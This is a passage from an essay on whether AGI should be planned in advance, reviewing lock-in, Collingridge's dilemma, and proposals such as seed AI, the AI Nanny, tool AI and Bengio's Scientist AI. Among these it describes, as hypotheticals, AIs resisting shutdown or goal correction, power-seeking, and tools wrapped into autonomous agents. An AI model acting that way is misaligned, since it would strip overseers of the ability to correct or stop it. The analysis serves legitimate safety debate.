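People also have to know what the parts of a project are before they can plan the whole. In an online discussion, one person compared the difficulty of AGI to that of colonising Mars. Another replied that Mars was a concrete problem because you could write a to-do list that included rockets, fuel and life support, while nobody knew how to write one for AI. That is somewhat less true now, because developers have a good idea of what to buy for their next model, even if they cannot list everything between that model and AGI.

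Governments could create a single project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers one that several governments would sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Such a project would have an owner who could plan it as a whole. But Forethought says its desirability depends on the realistic alternatives, such as a US-only government project or private companies under regulation. Governments would have to choose the joint project on its merits, since a large total cost does not create one.

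London's rebuilding after the Great Fire of 1666 also suggests a middle course between a master plan and no plan. Christopher Wren and others drew up grand new street layouts, but the owners wanted their old plots back, and the City was rebuilt largely on its old layout. To reduce the risk from future fires, however, Parliament required brick or stone walls and a few standard types of house. The equivalent for AGI would be a testing or security rule that binds every developer but doesn't dictate their designs.

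### Lock-in without a planner

A defender of the argument can give up Unity and still have a case, because an unplanned result can be as hard to reverse as a planned one. For example, nobody planned London's old street lines, and they are still there.

In a 1989 paper on competing technologies, the economist W. Brian Arthur described how this happens. When technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, small early accidents can decide which one wins, and the winner may not be the best. Each buyer makes a sensible choice given what everyone else already has, but the buyers never get to choose together.

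For example, internet addresses would have been easy to lengthen when they were designed in the 1970s, but changing them since has been slow. The designers gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Vint Cerf, one of the designers, later said that he had thought of the system as an experiment. The central pool of unused addresses ran out in 2011. Engineers had specified a replacement with 128-bit addresses in the 1990s, but only about half of Google's users connect with it today. The old and new systems cannot communicate directly, so a network that moves early gains little until the others follow.

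This preserves part of the argument but narrows its conclusion. The internet's designers should have thought harder about the length of an address, but they did not need to plan online shopping. If AGI is similar, people should decide early on the few things that others will build on or be unable to undo, and can leave the rest to ad hoc development.

The cost of something is a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. AI chips are very expensive, but they can run many kinds of model, and their owners replace them within several years. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, costs almost nothing, but nobody can take them back once others have copied them.

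Money does create one kind of lock-in. Milmo describes AGI as a keystone of the promise to investors of profitable work without the cost of human labour. A company that has borrowed on that promise has a strong reason to resist a later decision to build something narrower, even if its chips could run the narrower system.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Deciding early often fails to prevent lock-in, for reasons Collingridge (1980) explained in *The social control of technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms are and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what to change. By the time they know, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

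Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harms are now clear, but change is slow because so many other things depend on the car.

This is a problem for the argument from cost, which works only if Lock-in and Foresight are true at the same time, and Collingridge thought that they rarely are.

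He thought people choosing a new technology act in ignorance, which is worse than risk because they cannot even list what might happen. So instead of relying on better forecasts, he advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and reverse it at little expense. Applied to AGI, this advice would favour systems that people can test in small pieces, switch off and replace. It would count against a single worldwide design and against a race in which nobody has time to look for mistakes.

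Croy objected that being able to correct a mistake costs money, and nobody can say early on how much it is worth spending. A carmaker in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have priced the equipment to monitor it. It is also unclear whether one choice keeps more options open than another, since every choice closes some and opens others. The number of *good* options left matters more, but judging that takes the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy added that it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility and move faster when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS.

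His own remedy was to pursue several different approaches while people know very little, make sure that some of them are easy to correct, and narrow the field as forecasts improve. Ad hoc development may not produce much variety, so this remedy may favour it less than it first seems to. The leading AI companies all train large neural networks on similar chips, because each of them would be taking a risk by doing something else. Someone might have to fund a variety of approaches deliberately.

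Collingridge was also too pessimistic about some technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews forty years of experience and finds that regulators have often coped well. For example, they coped well with pollution from new kinds of factory because the chemistry was already familiar.

Nuclear power is a more surprising success, since Collingridge considered it the clearest case of his dilemma. The article puts Chernobyl's toll at about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. In the United States alone, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. On those figures, replacing the country's coal plants with Soviet reactors would have reduced deaths even if there had been three accidents as deadly as Chernobyl every year. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but there were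 few reactors, competent organisations ran most of them, and designers could add multiple layers of protection.

AGI shares some of these features. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. But a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a disk. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases, and general intelligence fits that description closely. It also warns that regulators usually catch up after the damage has grown, which works only if nature can recover and nothing collapses suddenly. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether we could recover from the damage it might cause.

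Studying such matters in advance also has a poor record. The same article finds that formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments have rarely guided collective decisions as their founders hoped, and that they drifted towards easier questions or turned into paperwork. It also cites work on fisheries, where nobody knows how large a catch is safe and the people who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate. A worldwide study of AGI would face similar pressure from companies that have already bought the chips.

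### Small steps and very large projects

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended deciding as you go in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). The textbook method was to settle your goals, list every option, work out all the consequences and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. He argued that officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one and adjust. If a step is a mistake, they can usually correct it with the next.

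Lindblom also pointed out that people can agree on a policy even when they could never agree on its purpose. In the 1950s, liberals in Congress wanted to extend old-age insurance because it strengthened federal welfare, while conservatives supported the extension because it might weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. Feinberg wanted humanity to settle its goals first, but Lindblom's example suggests that he had the order wrong. Governments might agree to test powerful models without agreeing on what AGI is for.

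Lindblom admitted that his method, muddling through, could miss an excellent policy because no series of small steps led to it. AGI raises a worse problem. Muddling through is good advice only when small steps have small consequences, and an inexpensive step toward AGI can have enormous ones. One more training run may be a routine purchase for the company, but if the resulting model can improve itself quickly, there might be no later step in which to correct the mistake.

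Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the best evidence on how well people plan very large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on data from more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations, 73% for IT projects and 1% for solar farms. About one in six IT projects had extreme overruns, which averaged 447%.

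These numbers are evidence against planning AGI as a single project. Planners who misjudge a payroll system by a factor of five are unlikely to foresee what AGI will do to society decades from now. However, the numbers don't show that ad hoc development is cheaper, because an effort with no overall budget, such as the internet, has no overrun to measure.

Flyvbjerg wants people to plan for longer, using models and trials in which mistakes are cheap, and then to build quickly from many copies of a simple part. Solar farms are built this way, and data centres can be built in much the same way, with rows of identical racks. AI models are harder to budget for, since each new one is partly an experiment.

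### A worked example

Suppose there are two designs for AGI, each equally likely to be the better one. Either costs 100 to build. The better design will be worth 200 when finished, and the other will be worth 50. A builder who picks one at random and sticks with it can expect a net gain of 25, which is half of 200 plus half of 50, minus 100.

Now suppose a study costing 10 would reveal the better design. The builder gets 200, minus 100 for building and 10 for the study, which leaves 90.

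The builder could also start at once, learn on the way and switch designs if the first was wrong. The builder has to pay the switching cost, *s*, half the time, so the expected result is 100 − 0.5*s*. Studying first is better only if *s* is more than 20. If *s* is more than 150, switching costs more than it gains, so the builder is locked in to the worse design and the expected result is back to 25.

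But the study may reveal nothing, because people can learn which design is better only by building. A builder who pays for the study and then sticks with a blind choice can expect 15. Even if the builder can switch later, they are always 10 worse off than one who started at once.

Most studies fall somewhere between perfect and useless. If a study picks the better design with probability *p*, and the builder can still switch afterwards, the expected result is 90 − (1 − *p*)*s*. For switching costs up to 150, studying first wins when

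(*p* − 0.5) × *s* > 10.

The left side is how much better the study is than a coin toss, multiplied by the cost of switching. The right side is the price of the study.

| Switching cost | Start at once | Perfect study first | Study that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 | 82 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 150 | 25 | 90 | 30 |

The cost of building, 100, does not appear in the condition. Raising it makes AGI a worse investment, but it strengthens the case for studying first only if it also raises the cost of switching, *s*. If switching means starting again, *s* is whatever the builder has already spent, so even a perfect study is worth its price only when the builder would otherwise spend more than 20 before noticing the mistake. An enormous project whose mistakes show up early should therefore begin without a study, while a much smaller one whose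 mistakes appear only at the end may need years of study.

The argument from cost depends on how expensive it is to switch and on whether people can get the knowledge they need before they build. Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky in 2001 that his project needed fairly thorough design, but also early experiments that fed back into the design. In the example, such an experiment is worth running if it costs little and raises *p*.

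Suppose that the worse design does 1,000 worth of irreversible damage, rather than merely being disappointing as the example has assumed so far. Choosing blindly now gives −500, so the builder should not start without better information. Choosing after a perfect study still gives 90. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared designing a safe AI that early to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, replied that the stakes were different. In terms of the example, Karnofsky doubted that *p* could be much above a half, while Tallinn was stressing the 1,000 in possible damage. Both can be right, in which case the best choice is to wait until a study can provide useful information.

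The answer also depends on whose costs *s* includes. Suppose that switching costs 70 in all, but the developer pays only 10 and the rest falls on workers, customers and governments that have already adapted to the first design. Counting only its own costs, the developer expects 95 from starting at once and 90 from studying first, so it starts. With everyone's costs included, starting at once is worth only 65.

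## What kinds of AGI could be chosen?

People can choose the form of AGI in advance only if there are at least two distinct kinds that stay distinct once built. The main proposals disagree about whether AGI should be one machine or many, and whether it should act on its own or leave action to people.

### One machine or many

Mahoney wanted as many machines and owners as possible. In 2008 he proposed a network of competing narrow AIs, built independently by different people. To a user it would look like an email program with no "To" box. Anything the user typed would go into a public pool, and the network would send it to any person or machine that might have an answer.

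The difficult part is getting each message to the right specialist. In Mahoney's design, every computer keeps copies of the messages its neighbours send, which show which subjects the neighbours cover. When a new message arrives, the computer estimates how much information the message shares with those copies and forwards it to the neighbours that match best. Even random forwarding would work to some extent. If every computer passed a message on to two others, the number of recipients would roughly double at each step, and twenty or thirty steps would cover most of a million computers. A computer that forwarded messages more accurately would gain a better reputation, and its owner could then charge advertisers more for a high place in the rankings.

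Mahoney thought Google, Microsoft and the governments that regulate them controlled too much of what people see on the internet, and he hoped to take power from them. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *P2P AGI*, which cites his design, says it would be dystopian for one organisation, particularly a corporation, to create and control an AGI.

Abram Demski, who questioned Mahoney about the design in 2011, suspected that large organisations would run the busiest parts of the network anyway. Mahoney agreed that they would keep the advantage of a higher reputation, but thought they would no longer hold more content than anyone else. So far Demski looks right, because the most capable systems are large general models from a handful of companies, and one such model can do the work of many narrow programs.

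A more serious problem is that people choosing this network would choose only a message format and a way of ranking senders, not what the specialists do. Mahoney warned that once people started using the protocol, they would be "stuck with it". Anyone could connect a program that runs frauds or designs viruses. A bad reputation would keep honest users away from it, but wouldn't deter customers who want those services.

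Yudkowsky's seed AI is at the other extreme and might pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up. Its appeal is that people would have to get only one machine right, and that machine could protect them from all later ones. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) argues that a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. Control requires the machine's goals to survive every rewrite of its design, which is the central problem of Friendly AI. In a conversation that GiveWell published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn calls such takeoffs one-way transitions that people could neither correct nor reverse.

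Mahoney thinks that an AI in a closed environment cannot improve itself recursively, roughly because a program running by itself gains almost no new information. This limits what it can know about the outside world, but it can still use the information it has to become much more skilled. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself and overtook the best existing chess program within hours. It is only a partial counterexample, because its learning method stayed fixed. Karnofsky had pointed out in 2011 that a program can teach itself chess because engineers can simulate chess perfectly, but that nobody can simulate the whole world. A seed AI would probably need a lot of contact with the world, which would make it slower and easier to notice.

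*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AGI that would stop others from building a seed AI and would not become one itself. It might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel picked for convenience, it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

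The AI Nanny would give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they want. Goertzel thought that nobody could halt technology, that increasingly small groups could use it to do increasing damage, and that humans would become less able to monitor them all. He did not want a permanent ban on new technology, but he also considered a guardian that would prevent the Singularity forever in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

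According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny AI would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. The Nanny would barely modify itself, so its builders would avoid the hard problem of showing that its goals survive radical change. But they would still have to write goals for a machine that runs the planet, and to obey the rule about majorities, the machine would have to predict what billions of people would object to. Goertzel wanted it to be open-minded about whether it had misread its goals, but admitted that it might misread that goal too. He also imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, and offered no remedy.

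Goertzel was also too quick to dismiss the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs with goals tend to seek resources and power. He replied that this applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have none. But even without rivals, a machine with almost any goal can achieve more if it has more resources, and can achieve nothing once someone switches it off. A Nanny with a 200-year mandate would have a reason to resist people who wanted to end the mandate in year five.

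Goertzel called his own Nanny proposal odious, and by the age of 59 he was arguing for nearly the reverse. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he wants AGI to run on a worldwide network with no central owner, using Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. He expects that a group which copied the software and left would gain little, because most of the intelligence would lie in the shared knowledge and cooperation it left behind. People could also read much of the system's reasoning, which is hard to do with today's neural networks. But he concedes that an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network might be enough for terrorists to design a plague, the kind of threat he had wanted the Nanny to stop.

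### Machines that leave the acting to people

Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute had overlooked "tool" AI, a simpler product than "agent" AI. His 2012 critique, part of which was reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no goal of its own to maximise.

He had described the idea to Tallinn a year earlier. The core of the program would be two lines of code, one that predicts what would follow from a possible action and one that prints the prediction. A user states a goal, reads the plan, adds a constraint such as taking a certain road, and gets a new plan. The user has a chance to notice a terrible plan before anything happens.

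Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable, because somebody only has to connect a trivial "master" program that asks the tool what to do next and then does it. He imagined one that kept asking which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that hooking up Google Maps to drive your car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. In 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Karnofsky did agree that the tool would be enormously dangerous even without a master program, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted.

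Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, explained in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) why developers would be strongly tempted to build agents instead of tools, which are slower and less capable. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, which matters a great deal in share trading, for example, where programs decide within fractions of a second. Branwen also made the less obvious argument that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more time can learn faster than one that takes whatever a person gives it.

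The argument from speed is weaker where people have to check the result. An AI that designs a bridge in a minute instead of an hour saves little time if engineers then take a month to review the design.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that people will need a general agent. He describes a growing collection of AI services, including one that develops new services. Suppose a firm needs to translate contracts from Basque. The development service collects examples, then trains, tests and delivers a translator. It could translate better than any human without having plans of its own. As developers automate more of this work, AI speeds up AI research, but no single machine has to rewrite itself. Drexler expects the collection to become able to do almost anything that people hope to get from a superintelligence.

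Drexler imagines many specialists, as Mahoney did, but he cares about how limited each one's task is. Mahoney cared about who owns them, whereas a single company could run all of Drexler's services.

Drexler partly answers Branwen by arguing that human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can guide and monitor it from outside without approving each step. He acknowledges that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, give bad actors more power and produce addictive applications. He wants more research into how to keep a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

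His proposal has run into a commercial problem since 2019. Developers have found that one general model can replace many specialized ones, so a model that translates a firm's contracts can also write its software and negotiate with its suppliers. Someone then has to impose limits between tasks from outside the model, for instance by giving it only the documents and permissions each task requires.

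Bengio wants to change the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having any goals in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. The other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, with more weight on the more probable ones. For the risk of an action, that means

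P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose one theory has 95% of the weight and implies a 0.1% chance that an action does serious harm, while a second has the other 5% and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%. A system that used only the higher-weighted theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%, about twenty times lower. Bengio and his colleagues therefore want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated risk exceeds a limit. They also hope it will speed up scientific research, including AI safety research. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the Scientist AI.

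Tallinn's objection applies here too. Anyone who can ask which action is most likely to produce a given result can have another program carry it out. The guardrail is useful only when people are already running agents, so it might make agents safer but would not replace them. Averaging over the theories helps only if at least one is roughly right about the danger.

### What would people give up by keeping AI a tool?

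Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a world that allows only assistive tools with a world of autonomous agents. Sytsma starts from a standard model of economic growth, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology. Researchers improve the technology, but new ideas get harder to find. In Tool World only humans count as labour:

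Output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is capital, A is technology and L is the number of human workers. In Agent World, N agents join them:

Output = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65.

Here ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace, from 1 to 10. The number of agents depends on the amount of computing hardware, and society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on new hardware each year. Agents also do research, each as productive as 1 to 20 human researchers. A tool raises a human researcher's output by only 10 to 90%. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can start to copy themselves and may multiply faster as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges.

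| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's. A few extreme runs greatly raise this average, since a single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1 to it. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy is only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of hardware. The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, and Sytsma classes the range for that number as highly speculative.

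Sytsma's assumptions favour agents over tools. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace humans perfectly in any job, and that the change causes no unemployment or unrest. In the model, tools directly help only researchers, so an accountant with an AI assistant gets no more done than one without, except through the general advance of technology. If tools made every worker 20% more productive, output would rise by about 13% even with no extra capital, over four times the gain in Tool World by 2045.

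Sytsma also calculates that the safety of tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to make up for the lost output, counting only the years to 2045 and discounting at 8% a year. The lower figure is for the planners most averse to risk. Sytsma considers this a low bar if the danger is human extinction. By the same formula, even a planner with very little aversion to risk should choose tools if there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that agents would wipe out all output from the start.

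But the companies building AI do not bear most of that risk, and the gains from moving quickly are large. Sytsma estimates that reaching self-copying agents a year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's output.

Using agents for only part of the research workforce may also bring little benefit. In the runs where agents make up at least 90% of that workforce, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045, but it gains little where they make up less than a quarter. However, the runs with the highest share of agents also tend to have the most hardware and the most efficient agents, so they do not show how much one society would gain by raising its share from half to nine-tenths.

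### From chat to autonomous work

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a master program of the kind Tallinn had described. It gave the model a goal, prompted it for the next step, carried out that step and then prompted it again. Connecting a tool to a loop was as easy as Tallinn had expected, but Auto-GPT often repeated the same steps and finished few tasks.

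AI companies then trained their models to act, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser, and deep research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. OpenAI had trained deep research by rewarding success on browsing tasks. Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software on the user's computer. METR found that the best model of February 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour. By November that task length had risen to nearly five hours. In late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

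The same model often serves as both a tool and an agent. A user can ask it for advice in one window and let it change files in another. The two uses differ in the permissions the model has and the program around it. A society that chose tools would have to make that choice again whenever someone wrote a new program or granted a new permission.

Agents may in turn lead to self-improving systems. Goertzel observes that each generation of coding agents already helps to build the next. In *Import AI 437*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a proposal from Facebook researchers that people and AI improve AI together. The researchers prefer this to building self-improving AI, which they think is "fraught with danger for humankind". Clark considers their goal sensible but possibly hard to achieve. Clark has also reprinted a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close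 to automating AI research. Its backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. If the companies are right, the period in which people and AI do the research together may be short.

Tools, services and the Scientist AI are therefore easy to turn into something else, and would last only if people kept enforcing their limits. The Nanny and the seed AI would be far more stable because they could prevent anyone from building an alternative, but this would also make a flawed one very dangerous and hard to correct.

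A society that wanted to stop at narrow AI would also have to know where narrow AI ends. Transpolitica's chapter *To AGI or not AGI?* points out that nobody knows which improvements to existing systems would produce AGI. In 2021, four DeepMind researchers suggested that learning from reward might be enough to produce it. If so, the society would have to restrict scaling of ordinary systems without knowing how much was safe.

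### Is AGI the right thing to choose?

People may disagree about which of these proposals are kinds of AGI. Mahoney wanted to automate paid work, so he could count Drexler's services as AGI once they did all such work. Someone who thinks of AGI as a single mind would say that Drexler had found a way to avoid AGI.

A 2025 paper, *Position: Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, calls this kind of confusion the "illusion of consensus" and argues that talk of AGI worsens it and five other traps. One of these is the "goal lottery", in which luck and incentives decide which goals researchers adopt, regardless of the goals' merits. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers use the promise of a general system to put off deciding what it should be able to do. The paper recommends that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and give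 more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

The paper argues that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because even a precise one would push the field towards a single overriding goal when it ought to have many. The term has also become so associated with hype that using it makes it harder for researchers to tell the public what is real. If researchers do want a common goal, the paper suggests benefiting and supporting people.

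This is good advice for choosing research projects. A hospital that wants to detect sepsis earlier can tell whether it has succeeded, and can compare a narrow tool with an agent on the same patients. The advice is less helpful for avoiding danger, because developers can arrive at a general agent by pursuing one specific goal after another. Today's agents largely came about this way, as companies improved their models at writing code, then at using a browser, then at working for longer without help. People who want to rule out a certain kind of machine still need a name for it, but they could pick a more exact one than AGI, such as a system that can copy itself to other computers or work for a week without anyone's approval.

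## Should the design and goals be settled before building starts?

Goertzel's AI Nanny and Yudkowsky's seed AI would be worth having only if their builders could give them the right goals. The early AGI community disagreed about how builders would learn to do that. Yudkowsky came to think they must work out the goals, and a design that keeps those goals in place, before they switch anything on. Goertzel and several others thought people could work out very little about the goals of a thinking machine until they had one to study.

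### A machine that allows one attempt

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions help people and do not harm them. Such an AI has to stay Friendly however intelligent it becomes. Its builders can't count on it being too stupid to cause trouble or use false beliefs to keep it in line, because both methods fail once the AI is clever enough.

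Yudkowsky took his standard of caution from engineering. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to think like the engineer and plan for an AI that redesigns its own mind without help, becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, and has its own nanotechnology, so that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Nobody could shut down that AI if something went wrong, so the first version would have to be free of any error that people couldn't recover from.

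Yudkowsky argued that the stakes count as well as the odds, so even a critic who expects slower progress should not dismiss these concerns as far-fetched. A traffic-control AI endangers a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a superintelligence endangers everyone. Six billion people were alive in 2001, and 0.1% of six billion is six million, so by strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of endangering everyone would matter about as much as the certainty of endangering a few million. Yudkowsky did not apply the arithmetic that strictly, but he thought it pointed in the right direction. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so he saw planning for it as more than insurance against a remote danger.

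Yudkowsky thought complete lists of moral rules, which "get it right the first time" might suggest, were worse than useless on their own. He distinguished the *content* of Friendliness (the decisions an AI ought to make) from its *acquisition* (the ability to learn those decisions) and its *structure* (whatever makes the AI want to learn them). He considered programmer errors nearly certain, including basic philosophical ones, and he wanted a structure that could recover from them.

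Suppose the programmers tell an AI never to let anyone swallow poison, forgetting that many cancer drugs are poisonous. An AI with a good structure would treat the instruction as a clumsy attempt to say something else, and ask what they meant. One with a bad structure would treat it as the goal itself and might stop the programmers from changing it.

On this view, only the structure has to be right before the AI starts to improve itself, and people can correct the content later. This makes the case for settling the design first more modest than it sounds. But the structure is also the hardest part to check, because an AI too weak to resist correction looks much the same whether or not it would resist if it could.

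### Why Yudkowsky stopped

In 2001 Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to hire engineers and start building. That ended in late 2002, when he realised what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if anyone had built them (Yudkowsky, 2008, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*).

Yudkowsky credits the change to a new understanding of optimisation, the search through a vast range of possibilities for the few that meet a target. Very few of the goals a machine might have would be good for people, so a builder who doesn't know how to give it a good one will almost certainly fail to do so. Other AGI researchers told him that he couldn't be sure their designs would fail. To him, this was like defending a lottery ticket on the grounds that nobody could be sure it would lose.

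He had accepted in 2001 that Friendliness was a problem, but he carried on because he didn't really believe he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car crashes and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had argued carefully for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but he now saw that the risk would have killed him however good his arguments were. The only rule that could have saved him while he was still ignorant was not to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

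Yudkowsky lost standing among his peers when he stopped. People who worked on AGI gave credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write it as soon as they had funding. Yudkowsky thought they had no category for someone who intended to build an AGI, could not do it yet, and was working on what was missing. This discourages planning, because the longer a team plans before writing code, the less it looks like an AGI team.

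The usual objection was that if a careful project waits, a careless one will finish first. Yudkowsky used to say this himself, but he came to suspect that the people who said it feared losing a race more than they feared their own mistakes. He also pointed out, correctly, that even the best project in the world can kill everyone if it is not good enough. But a team that expects someone else to launch a worse machine next year still has to compare the two, and launching its own may offer the best available chance of a good outcome, even if that chance is poor.

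One reader, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Another reader answered the second point by noting that if the plan is to launch only an AI that you know is Friendly, leaving out the Friendliness won't get you there sooner. On the first point, the same reader conceded that thinking about AGI designs might provide a crucial insight, as studying statistics might, but still did not want anyone to make a real attempt at building one.

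### Building in order to learn

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out the opposite plan. They doubted that anyone could prove an AGI Friendly. A proof would need big advances in several branches of mathematics and an exact definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers have struggled for centuries to put human morality in exact terms. It would probably also need an exact description of the world in which the AGI will act, and physics still has no complete and consistent theory. So they aimed for an AGI that was "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, and suggested nine ways to improve the odds:

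1. Build the AGI so that it can acquire ethical knowledge of several kinds and combine them.
2. Teach it ethics through plenty of interaction that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain", the joint intelligence of people and computers on the internet.
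6. Help people with opposing views to reach a consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The eighth point is the core of the build-and-learn case. Each new system would test the current theory of ethics and raise unforeseen questions, and the theory would then guide the next system. Because OpenCog was open source, outsiders could also look for specific flaws in a real design, which they can't do when the design is secret or doesn't exist.

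Goertzel and Pitt offered the ninth point as a safety measure, though it sounds reckless next to Yudkowsky's rule. They thought that computers and software tools would keep improving until people with little interest in ethics could reach AGI by brute force, and that a careful group had to get well ahead before then. Today's leading models do owe a great deal to brute force, in the form of enormous amounts of computing power, and OpenCog was not ahead when they arrived.

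The fourth point is the main factual disagreement with Yudkowsky. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that builders can control how quickly an AGI first improves itself, which would give them time to notice and fix mistakes. But if the AGI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few hours, builders won't have that time when they most need it.

The two sides also disagreed about which goals to aim for. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out the values all people would share when at their best, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. In 2010, Goertzel proposed instead looking for a compact and consistent set of values close to those humanity holds now. Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference with Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be non-violent. Both methods would drop the desire to kill, Yudkowsky's because Bob himself aspires to be better,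 and Goertzel's because few people share the desire and it fits badly with everything else people value.

The two methods might give different answers if half of humanity hated Martians. A team that settled the goals in advance would have to choose between them without having seen either in use.

Critics who want the design settled first can reasonably ask how much better than even the odds should be. If ten groups each launch an AGI that could ruin everything, and each AGI has an independent 80% chance of being Friendly, the chance that all ten are Friendly is about 11%. Improving the odds for each project is enough only if there are very few projects, or if the first Friendly AGI can protect people from the others.

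### Education or design

In April 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, put the case for settling design and goals first to two AGI researchers, including Pei Wang of Temple University, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Wang argued that an intelligent system's goals must change with its experience, so nobody can fix them in advance by design. He thought a Friendly AI would mainly be the result of a good education, and that AGI researchers could no more guarantee a safe AI than parents could guarantee that their baby would never become a criminal.

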